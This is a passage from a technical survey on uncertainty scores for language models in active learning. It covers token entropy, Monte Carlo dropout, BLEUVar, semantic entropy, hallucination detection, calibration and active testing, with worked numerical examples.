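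The connection between the two entropies also provides a check on reported figures. If every step of a greedy output has zero entropy, sampling from the same distribution must give that output every time. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models gave wrong multiple-choice answers with token entropies below 0.001 bits. In one example, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered D at 0.000 bits, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, so the samples cannot have come from the distribution with zero entropy.

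A difference in temperature could explain the mismatch. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model samples a token. A temperature near zero moves almost all the probability to the most likely token, so entropy computed after that adjustment is close to zero for every input. Moslonka and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a program for running open models, typically return probabilities from before the adjustment. Researchers who write their own code also have to compute entropy from the unadjusted probabilities.

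### Scores called "maximum entropy" and "predictive entropy"

The names of entropy scores don't reliably indicate their formulas. *STAR* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of active learning for large language models, uses "maximum entropy" to mean total token entropy. "Maximum" probably refers to choosing the inputs with the highest entropy. The term is easy to confuse with maximum token entropy, the highest entropy at any single step of an output.

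"Predictive entropy" usually means the entropy of a model's distribution over whole outputs, but Zhang and colleagues use it for the negative log-probability of the reference answer. This is not an entropy, because it uses the probability of only one text. It also can't be computed before labelling, because it requires the reference answer.

*IUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty in long answers, defines predictive entropy as the entropy of the output, but its formula includes only the tokens that the model wrote. The formula multiplies each token's log-probability by the token's probability, sums the products and reverses the sign. If both factors use the same probability, a token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.35 nats and one with probability 0.01 contributes only 0.05, so the less likely token counts as less uncertain.

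| Name | Used by | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-Ent | Fomicheva and colleagues | Mean token entropy |
| Entropy production rate | Moslonka and colleagues | Mean token entropy from the likeliest tokens only |
| Token-averaged predictive entropy | Liu and colleagues | Mean token entropy |
| Maximum entropy | Zhang and colleagues | Total token entropy |
| Predictive entropy | Zhang and colleagues | Negative log-probability of the reference answer |
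| Predictive entropy | *IUQ* | Sum of −p log p over the written tokens |
| Sequence entropy | Settles and Craven | Entropy over whole label sequences |

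## Lexical similarity across sampled outputs

Token probability and token entropy are computed from a single output, while lexical similarity is the average word overlap between several outputs generated for the same input. A low value is treated as a sign of uncertainty. For example, if ten translations of a sentence share few words, the model is probably uncertain how to translate it.

Greedy decoding from an unchanged network gives the same output every time, so either the network or the random draw of tokens has to vary between runs. Early versions of the score used Monte Carlo dropout to vary the network.

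### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting. At every training step, a random share of the network's units is set to zero, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Draw a random mask, which determines the units to switch off.
2. Run the input through the remaining network and record the output.
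3. Repeat with a new mask each time.
4. Measure how much the outputs differ.

Fomicheva and colleagues switched off 30% of the units, the same rate as in training, and ran each sentence through the model 30 times. Results on their development data improved very little after ten runs.

The reason for reading the differences as model uncertainty comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. In Bayesian statistics, training doesn't produce a single set of weights. It produces a distribution over all possible sets, in which those that fit the training data well are more probable. A prediction is then an average over this distribution:

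p(y | x) = average of p(y | x, w) over sets of weights w

Computing this average exactly is impossible for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates it, so each dropout mask can be treated as one draw from the distribution. Sets of weights that fit the training data equally well should give similar predictions for x if the data contain many examples like it, but can give different predictions if there are few. More examples like x would remove these differences, which is the defining property of model uncertainty.

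Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, tested this reading on a model trained to translate German into English. They ranked 6,000 test sentences, half German and half Dutch, by the disagreement between dropout runs. Dutch shares many words with German but did not appear in the training data. Translation quality in the more certain half was close to that for the German sentences alone, so most of the Dutch must have been in the less certain half. An acquisition function based on this score would send the Dutch sentences to the annotator first, which would waste money if the project only needs German.

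Fomicheva and colleagues ran a similar check with an Estonian–English model, comparing sentences from its domain with 500 Wikipedia sentences chosen for being unlike the training data. With dropout off, the mean log-probability of the translations was almost the same for both groups, at −0.440 and −0.445. Averaged over dropout runs, it was −0.592 for the in-domain sentences and −0.685 for the Wikipedia sentences.

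Dropout doesn't always give higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared it with two other Bayesian methods, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. The uncertainty from those two methods rose with distance from the training data, while dropout's stayed fairly uniform. The comparisons used simple numerical data, so they don't contradict the translation results, but they show that dropout's Bayesian interpretation doesn't guarantee a useful score.

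### Average similarity between pairs of outputs

Fomicheva and colleagues compared every pair of the N translations produced under different masks:

lexical similarity = sum of sim(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs / number of pairs

N outputs form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten outputs. They measured similarity with Meteor, a translation quality metric that counts shared stems and synonyms as matches, as well as identical words. The formula in their paper counts each pair in both directions but divides by the number of pairs counted once, so three identical outputs would score 2 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the ranking as long as every input has the same number of outputs.

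Two of their examples show the variation that the score measures. One Estonian sentence says that people fish for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. Under different masks, the model translated the two fish as "a silver thread and a penny", "a silver bullet and a candle" and "the chicken's gavel and the coffin". The model did well on a sentence about a split between internal and external viewpoints, and those translations differed only in using "gap" instead of "split" and in adding "however".

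### BLEU variance

BLEUVar, introduced by Xiao and colleagues, applies the idea of variance to text. The variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Sentences have no mean, but it is possible to measure how different two of them are. Xiao and colleagues used one minus BLEU, a translation measure between 0 and 1 that counts how many sequences of one to four tokens in one text also appear in the other. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Bayesian Active Summarization*, write the score as an average:

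BLEUVar = sum of (1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ))² over all i ≠ j / N(N − 1)

The sum includes each pair in both orders because swapping the two texts can change the BLEU score. Xiao and colleagues left out the division, so their values grow with the number of outputs and are not comparable with those of Gidiotis and Tsoumakas.

Squaring makes BLEUVar depend on how the similarities are distributed as well as on their average. The table compares two inputs with three outputs each and computes both scores from the same similarity values.

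| | Two outputs alike, one different | All three equally different |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise similarities | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squared dissimilarities | 0.04, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 |
| BLEUVar | **0.44** | **0.36** |

BLEUVar equals the square of one minus the mean similarity, plus the variance of the similarities. Both inputs have a mean of 0.4, which contributes 0.36, and the uneven one adds a variance of 0.08. The variance can make the two measures rank inputs in opposite orders. If the uneven input's similarities were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, its mean would rise to 0.43, making it more certain than the even input by lexical similarity. It would still be less certain by BLEUVar, at 0.39 compared with 0.36.

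The uneven case may not deserve the higher score. Two of its three outputs nearly agree, which could mean that the model usually gives one answer and one run went wrong. It could also mean that the input has two readings, in which case a label would be useful. More outputs help to tell these apart, because a single odd output affects two of the three pairs here but only nine of the 45 pairs when there are ten outputs.

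BLEU is also unreliable on short texts. It is the geometric mean of four match rates, for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, so it is zero if any of them is zero. As Tsvigun and colleagues point out, two outputs with fewer than four tokens cannot share a four-token sequence, so their BLEU is zero even if they are identical. A model that answers "Paris" every time therefore gets a BLEUVar of 1, the highest possible uncertainty. One dataset in their summarisation study uses email subject lines as summaries, and many of these are that short. Longer outputs also get a BLEU of zero if they share no four-token sequence, which is common with paraphrases. Tsvigun and colleagues also tested a version based on SacreBLEU, which smooths the zero counts.

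### Rescoring one output under different masks

Generating each output from scratch is slow because the network has to run once for each token. *Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by generating one translation with dropout off, then recalculating its probability under several dropout masks. This takes one run of the network per mask.

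Tsvigun and colleagues turned this into two acquisition functions. Let gᵢ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities under mask i. Expected normalised sequence probability (ENSP) is NSP averaged over the masks, and expected normalised sequence variance (ENSV) is the variance of the probabilities:

ENSP = 1 − mean of gᵢ

ENSV = mean of gᵢ² − (mean of gᵢ)²

| Behaviour over three masks | gᵢ | ENSP | ENSV |
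|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate every time | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Moderate on average, but variable | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Low every time | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |

ENSP does not distinguish the output with variable probabilities from the one with a steady 0.5. ENSV does, but it gives the outputs with a steady 0.1 and a steady 0.5 the same score. Fomicheva and colleagues say this is why the variance predicted translation quality less well than the mean.

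Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they used a model's own translations as extra training data and gave less weight to those the model seemed unsure of. Weighting by the mean lowered the final system's BLEU score from 46.23 to 45.22 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while weighting by the variance raised it to 46.77. Unlike Tsvigun and colleagues, they used the probability of the whole sentence without correcting for length. Weighting by the mean would therefore have given long sentences almost no influence on training, which may explain the drop.

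Rescoring shows how strongly the model supports one output, but not which other outputs it would have generated. When ENSP is high, the alternatives could be nonsense or good paraphrases.

### Varying the network or only the draw

Two outputs can differ because the model used different dropout masks, because it drew the tokens at random, or both. Published definitions of BLEUVar differ in which of these sources of variation they include, and that choice determines which kind of uncertainty the score measures.

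Suppose a model has to fill in one word in each of two sentences. In the first, both "big" and "large" are correct, and every mask gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In the second, the word is an unfamiliar drug name. Half the masks give one name a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and the other half give the reverse. The table shows how often two outputs would differ.

| How the two outputs are produced | Synonyms | Drug name |
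|---|---|---|
| Same mask, sampled tokens | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Different masks, greedy decoding | 0 | 0.50 |
| Different masks, sampled tokens | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Labelling should help with the drug name but not with the synonyms. Comparing greedy outputs from different masks ranks the sentences correctly, while comparing samples from the same mask reverses the order.

Xiao and colleagues' general definition of BLEUVar compares two outputs drawn from the same weights, and Tsvigun and colleagues repeat it. Taken literally, this definition measures only disagreement within each mask, which is mostly data uncertainty. In their experiments, however, Xiao and colleagues compared outputs from different masks, generated with beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several partial outputs at each step. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas also compared summaries from different masks, ten for each document.

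Deterministic decoding doesn't completely remove data uncertainty. If the dropout masks moved the probability of "big" between 0.48 and 0.52, the greedy choice would change about half the time, even though the probability barely changed. This is why a sentence with many good translations can have low lexical similarity even under dropout. Fomicheva and colleagues acknowledge that their score reflects the ambiguity of the source sentence as well as model uncertainty.

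BALD, described earlier for classifiers, separates the two kinds by using probabilities instead of finished outputs. If pᵢ is the next-token distribution under mask i, then

entropy of the average pᵢ = average entropy of the pᵢ + BALD

The left side is the total entropy. BALD, the part due to disagreement between masks, is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. In nats, the equation is 0.673 = 0.673 + 0 for the synonyms and 0.693 = 0.056 + 0.637 for the drug name. Total entropy is nearly the same for both sentences, but only the drug name has a high BALD. For the synonyms whose probabilities move between 0.48 and 0.52, BALD is below 0.001.

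For longer text, *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) computes BALD at each token of a fixed output and averages the results. The calculation is simple, but it has the same limitation as mean token entropy because it compares all masks after the same preceding tokens.

### Models trained without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout works best with a network that has learned to operate with missing units, and many current language models have not. According to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, the developers of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas those of Llama report none. Large models usually see their pretraining data only once, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. In their experiments, models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did better when pretrained without dropout. They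 still used dropout when they fine-tuned their models on smaller datasets for several passes. An active learning project could also use dropout when it fine-tunes its model in each round, although the model would be exposed to dropout for much less time than if it had been pretrained with it.

Some researchers force dropout on when they compute the score. Sengupta and colleagues, who study training a small model to imitate a larger one, do this at a rate of 0.1 with three runs per text. To check that the result wasn't constant, they scored 500 texts with GPT-2 XL and OPT-2.7B. BALD was above zero for every text, with means of 0.049 and 0.152. But switching off random units will cause some disagreement in almost any network, whether or not it reflects gaps in training. GPT-2 was also pretrained with dropout, so this doesn't test a model that never had it.

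Keeping dropout on at inference can also make predictions less accurate. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 models with between 4 million and 355 million parameters to judge whether an answer or a continuation was correct. With dropout at 0.1, ten of the 19 were less accurate than with dropout off. A RoBERTa model already specialised for question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. These figures are averages over individual runs, and combining the predictions of all 100 runs might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Still, if the individual runs are close to guessing, we can learn little about the input from their disagreement.

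A deep ensemble, a set of separately trained models, provides variation without dropout. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the computing resources this requires as prohibitive for models with billions of parameters, and proposes using small draft models to estimate the large model's uncertainty.

Another option is to add a small network whose predictions vary with a random input. Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025), in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, attached one to BERT. It takes BERT's final internal representation and a random vector, and they computed BALD from the predictions for different vectors without rerunning BERT for each one. Choosing training data by BALD worked about as well as choosing it by plain entropy, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty brought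 little benefit in their classification tasks.

The most common approach with large models is to sample several outputs without changing the network. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores, including several that measure the lexical or semantic agreement between responses sampled from one model. The agreement scores need only the text of the responses, so they also work with commercial models that return no probabilities.

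Sampling requires the researcher to choose a temperature. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, two samples differ 42% of the time. This falls to 26% at 0.5 and rises to 48% at 2. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that temperature significantly affected how well such scores worked. Raising it makes samples more varied but less accurate.

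*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) defines data uncertainty as the entropy of a single fixed model, and model uncertainty as the average difference between that model's predictions and those of other plausible sets of weights. Under these definitions, sampling from one model cannot reveal model uncertainty. More training data could still change how much the samples vary. For example, a model that has rarely seen a drug's name may spread its probability over several names, so its samples will differ because of something it has yet to learn.

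### Paraphrases and repeated mistakes

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two outputs agree. "The firm dismissed 200 workers" and "Two hundred employees lost their jobs at the company" report the same event, but the only word they share is "the". If a model produces both as summaries of an article, their low lexical similarity makes the article look worth labelling. Meteor's synonym matching helps with pairs such as "firm" and "company", but not when the whole sentence is built differently.

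Outputs can also share most of their words but contradict each other. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share six words out of seven. A model that alternated between them would appear fairly certain by this measure, even though a label could settle the disagreement.

A mistake that the model repeats in every sample is harder to detect. If the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia with a probability of 0.99, all ten samples will be "Sydney" about 90% of the time. Lexical similarity is then at its maximum, so it misses the mistake, as NSP does. Dropout reveals the error only if some masks produce another answer. If the training data repeated the misconception often, all plausible sets of weights may reproduce it. A better measure of similarity cannot help either, because the outputs are the same.

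### Comparing meanings instead of words

To deal with paraphrases, researchers have compared the meanings of answers instead of their word overlap. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Multiple Correct Outputs* (Jedoui, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) did this for questions about images. A model asked what a dog is wearing might answer "glasses", "a pair of glasses" or "spectacles". Scores such as entropy and least confidence treat these as competing answers, and in the paper's experiments they did no better than random selection.

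Their method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They first trained an embedding space on 70,000 descriptions of image regions, so that different descriptions of similar images ended up close together. They then ran each question through the answering model 20 times with a dropout rate of 0.5, and added up the variance of the resulting embeddings:

embedding disagreement = Var(dimension 1) + Var(dimension 2) + …

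This score works like BLEUVar, but it uses distance in the embedding space instead of word overlap. If all 20 runs produce paraphrases of one another, the outputs' embeddings are close together and the score is low.

The model's internal representations were too noisy to use directly, and choosing questions by their variance gave results similar to random selection. The researchers therefore converted each representation into a written answer and embedded that answer instead. Their method then outperformed the existing uncertainty scores on both datasets. They report that it was five times more cost-efficient on Visual Genome and three times more on VQA 2.0. The result suggests that disagreement can be a useful guide for choosing training data once paraphrases no longer count as disagreement. However, it comes from short answers about images, and a new project might not have additional data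 like the 70,000 descriptions.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which needs no special training of the language model. It has three steps:

1. Sample several outputs from the model.
2. Group the outputs that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

Two outputs belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A smaller network trained to recognise entailment classifies the pairs. It takes each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone isn't a claim. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its classifications by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

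In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three answers is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two gives Paris a total probability of 0.9 and a semantic entropy of 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", no answers would be grouped and the semantic entropy would also be 0.94.

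Researchers estimate semantic entropy from the samples. Kuhn and colleagues' formula averages −log p over the groups, giving each group equal weight. In the example, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33, because London counts as much as Paris. Aichberger and colleagues weight each group by its estimated probability, as the definition of entropy requires, and report that this works better.

A small number of samples can also miss a meaning. If an alternative answer has a probability of 5%, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues therefore look for alternatives deliberately. They identify the words that matter most to the first output's meaning, replace one with a likely word that would change that meaning, and let the model continue from there. In a sentence about Einstein proposing the theory of relativity, replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little, so the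 method would replace the name instead. The method then adjusts the weights of these outputs because they were not drawn at random.

Semantic entropy is usually computed from one fixed model, so by the definition of Aichberger and colleagues it measures only data uncertainty. It ignores differences in phrasing but still counts differences between correct answers. A model asked several times to name a large city in France could answer Lyon, Marseille and Toulouse, which form three groups even though all are correct. Semantic entropy also suits short answers better than long ones. Two good summaries of the same article will rarely contain exactly the same facts, so neither entails the other. Ten summaries could easily form ten groups, and if this happens for every article in the pool, the grouping no longer helps rank the articles.

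## How well the scores predict wrong outputs

The first assumption behind uncertainty sampling is that outputs with high uncertainty scores tend to be worse. In translation, the scores track quality moderately well. For chat models, how well they predict quality depends heavily on the task, and they sometimes do worse than guessing.

### Translations rated by people

Fomicheva and colleagues built translation systems for six language pairs, with training data ranging from 564,000 sentence pairs for Nepali–English to 23.7 million for English–German. They used the systems to translate Wikipedia sentences and paid professional translators to rate the results from 0 to 100. Six translators rated each of the 1,000 test translations per language pair. The table gives the correlation between each score and the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Entropy's sign is reversed, so a higher correlation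 always means the score predicts quality better.

| Language pair | Mean log-probability | Mean token entropy | Mean log-probability, dropout | Lexical similarity, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Estonian–English | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Nepali–English | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| English–Chinese | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
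| English–German | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Token entropy uses more information than token probability, but it predicted quality better only for Nepali and Sinhala, the two languages with the least training data.

Dropout helped with every language pair. Averaging a translation's log-probability over 30 dropout runs helped most for Estonian, raising the correlation from 0.49 to 0.64. Lexical similarity did best for Nepali and Sinhala, but for German it did worse than the log-probability without dropout, which takes much less computation.

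Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a score accounts for. For the log-probability without dropout, that share is 42% for Romanian and 4% for German. Most of the German translations were good, with the middle half of the ratings between 81 and 93, compared with 50 to 92 for Romanian. Raters of the same German translation differed by 14 points on average, so many of the differences in quality were too small for people to agree on. Even a system trained on 7,000 rated translations reached a correlation of only 0.27 for German. An active learning project could have the same problem in its later rounds, because a better model produces fewer bad outputs to find.

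A terrible translation can also have nearly the same average as a much better one. Two of the Estonian sentences had mean log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48, but their translations were rated 62 and 1. In the translation rated 1, high probabilities for common function words offset low probabilities for the words that carried the meaning.

Better systems do not always have more informative scores. On 400 Estonian sentences, sampling each token instead of using beam search lowered the average rating from 59 to 42 but raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.53. Combining four separately trained systems improved both, raising the rating to 61 and the correlation to 0.54.

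### Hallucinations in chat models

Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 scores on three models tuned to follow instructions: Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. There were four tasks, with about 2,000 outputs per model in each:

- Writing from a source, such as summarising an article. An output was wrong if human annotators had marked any statement in it that the source didn't support.
- Short answers to factual questions based on Wikipedia.
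- Long answers on Wikipedia topics.
- Questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so.

A larger Llama model judged the outputs in the last three tasks. The table shows the chance that a wrong output had a higher uncertainty score than a right one, averaged over the three models. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Extra computation | Writing from a source | Short answers | Long answers | Invented things |
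|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Mean token entropy | None | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | Ten samples | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, entailment network | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Total negative log-probability | None | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Entailment network | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
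| CocoaMSP | Ten samples, similarity network | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Output length | None | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

ROUGE-L measures how much two texts overlap by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Claim-conditioned probability uses the ten most likely tokens at each step and counts only the probability of tokens that contradict the chosen one, so synonyms don't raise the uncertainty. CocoaMSP multiplies the total negative log-probability by how much the sampled outputs differ in meaning.

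Perplexity, token entropy and lexical similarity helped somewhat in predicting which short answers were wrong, but helped little with long ones. On the other two tasks, five of their six results were below 0.5, so wrong outputs tended to look more certain than right ones. For Llama 2 13B, a wrong response about an invented thing had higher perplexity than a right one only 25% of the time. Choosing examples by high perplexity would have favoured questions the model already responded to correctly.

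The best of the free scores was the total negative log-probability, which is the logarithm of perplexity without the division by length. Much of its advantage may come from length. When writing from a source, Llama 2 13B hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its outputs and 85% of the longest fifth. Among outputs of similar length, the total still identified Mistral's errors fairly well, at 0.64 to 0.75, but for both Llama models it was close to guessing or worse. For those models, choosing the inputs with the longest outputs might work as well, though those outputs could take longer to label.

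The poor results on long answers partly reflect how the benchmark defines an error. Answers had to be detailed as well as accurate, and needed 32 supported claims for full marks on detail. An answer with ten claims would have counted as wrong even if all ten were true. The task also allows many different acceptable answers. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* that such variety is especially large in open-ended tasks, and that most models cannot represent it separately from a lack of knowledge.

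When a model is nearly always wrong, even a good score finds few more errors than random selection. Llama 2 7B was wrong on 93% of the short answers it attempted, so a random batch of 100 would already contain about 93 errors. The measure in the table also covers the whole ranking, while an acquisition function selects only the most uncertain examples.

The scores that did well on one task often did badly on another. Agnimo and colleagues compared the rankings of the scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model, the average tau between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13. A good result on another task is therefore a weak reason to choose a score, and testing it on the new task requires labelled outputs. The figures also may not hold for current models, since the three models tested date from 2023. For the first task, the researchers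 could use only models whose outputs already had human annotations, and they kept the three small open-weight ones.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. An overconfident model might be right only 60% of the time at that probability.

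An acquisition function needs scores that rank inputs well, and scores can do this without being well calibrated. Suppose a model gives one group of answers a probability of 0.99 and gets 80% of them right, and gives another group 0.95 and gets 60% right. The model is badly overconfident, but the annotator still gets the worse group first. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.7 and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't rank the answers. Overconfidence harms selection if it changes the order of the inputs, or shrinks the differences between their scores until other influences determine the order.

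For longer texts, even measuring calibration is difficult. Fomicheva and colleagues describe two earlier studies of translation that reached opposite conclusions. Kumar and Sarawagi checked how often outputs matched a reference translation and found poor calibration. Ott and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the variation in human translations and found good calibration. Neither method is fully satisfactory, because a correct translation can differ from the reference and most sentences have only one reference.

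### Why instruction tuning and reinforcement learning cause overconfidence

A language model starts out by learning to predict text, and its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. Reinforcement learning gives it a different objective. Suppose that the evidence available to a model makes answer A right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its expected reward is

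0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If a model always answers A, and A is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1. This makes the model more useful to someone who wants one answer, but its token probabilities no longer reflect the 40% chance that A is wrong.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can add to the problem. It uses a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences, to score the language model's outputs. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. The paper also cites evidence that instruction tuning and synthetic training data are major causes of poor calibration.

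*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before instruction tuning and RLHF, which make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. The paper partly attributes this to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that developers who optimise for them reward guessing. The chat format also contributes, because tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Every score in this family uses the model's own output, so this bias would affect all of them.

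Tuning often makes models overconfident, but not always. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a way to correct the confidence of tuned models, cites several studies that found overconfidence after such training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that studies of language models have also found underconfidence. Reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward suits that purpose. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that bases the reward on the model's own token-level confidence instead of human ratings. The method improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

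Training for too long can also make the scores worse at predicting wrong outputs. When Fomicheva and colleagues trained their Estonian system for 60 passes over the data, the quality of its translations levelled off, but the correlation between quality and probability kept falling. Once a model predicts most of its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further by assigning them higher probabilities. This could be a particular risk in active learning, where researchers often train for several passes over a few hundred examples.

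### When the scores fall in a narrow band

If overconfidence moves nearly all the scores close to zero, small, irrelevant differences can determine the ranking. Suppose that hard inputs have an average NSP of 0.40 and easy ones 0.20, and that differences in phrasing add normally distributed noise to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A hard input then scores higher than an easy one more than 99% of the time. If further training reduces the averages to 0.04 and 0.02 and the noise shrinks in proportion, the ranking is as good as before. But if the averages become 0.12 and 0.10 and the standard deviation is still 0.05, the hard input scores higher only 61% of the time.

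A researcher can plot the scores for the pool before paying for any labels. If the scores fall in a narrow band, they may not separate hard examples from easy ones. The plot can't show whether the remaining differences reflect difficulty or phrasing, so the researcher also needs to check some outputs from both ends of the ranking. Rescaling the scores to spread them out doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

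### Active testing

Liu and colleagues used mean token entropy to choose which test questions to label, a task called active testing. It did no better than random selection on any of four benchmarks. They computed the entropy with a smaller model than the one being tested, because running the large one on every question would have taken more compute.

Semantic entropy failed too, so the researchers attributed the failures mainly to the estimator, a formula called LURE, rather than to paraphrases or overconfidence. If annotators label mostly hard questions, the model's accuracy looks lower than it is. LURE corrects for this by giving more weight to questions that were unlikely to be selected.

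The correction becomes unstable when different questions are hard for the two models. For example, a question might have only a tenth of the average chance of selection because the small model is certain about it. If selected, it counts about ten times as much as an average question. In a sample of 100, if the large model gets that question wrong, the estimated error rate rises by about ten percentage points instead of one. Such mismatches were common, so a few questions could dominate the estimate.

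The researchers replaced LURE with a method that makes much more cautious use of uncertainty:

1. Sample ten answers to each question from the small model.
2. Sort the questions into five groups by semantic entropy, with one group for those where the entropy is zero.
3. Give more labels to groups where the sampled answers disagree more.
4. Choose questions at random within each group.

The number of labels for a group is proportional to

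group size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where p is the average share of the ten samples that give the most common answer. The square root is 0 when all the samples agree and at most 0.5, so uncertainty can raise a group's labels per question by no more than two thirds. An ordinary acquisition function gives all the labels to the highest-scoring inputs.

The new method matched the accuracy of random selection with 144 labels instead of 200 on MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, and with 22 instead of 30 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Over four benchmarks, it needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, grouping the questions and giving each group labels in proportion to its size reduced the squared error by 8.6%. Giving more labels to the uncertain groups increased the reduction to 16.3%.

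Semantic entropy was informative, at least when averaged over groups of questions with short, checkable answers. The experiments don't show whether grouping would make token entropy informative too. LURE's instability is specific to estimating accuracy, since ordinary active learning doesn't reweight its examples as LURE does. But paraphrases and overconfidence can affect the choice of training data just as much as the choice of test questions.

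### Confident errors

None of the scores can detect an error that the model repeats confidently in every run, like the answer "Sydney" in the earlier example. Such an error ranks at the bottom, however serious it is. Information from outside the model can reveal it. On the short answers in the benchmark by Agnimo and colleagues, a network that compared outputs with the reference answers reached 0.90, while the best uncertainty scores reached about 0.75. Such a network can't help choose which examples to label, because unlabelled examples have no reference answers.

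Suppose a pool has 10,000 inputs. The model is uncertain about 2,000 and gets half of those wrong. It is confident about the other 8,000 and gets 10% of those wrong. It therefore makes 1,000 errors on the uncertain inputs and 800 on the confident ones.

| Batch of 500 | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by uncertainty | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Chosen at random | 50 | 40 | 90 |

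Uncertainty sampling finds almost three times as many errors as random selection, but none of the confident ones, which are 44% of the total. If the confident errors come from a misconception that affects many inputs, the 40 that random selection finds could be more useful than the additional uncertain errors.

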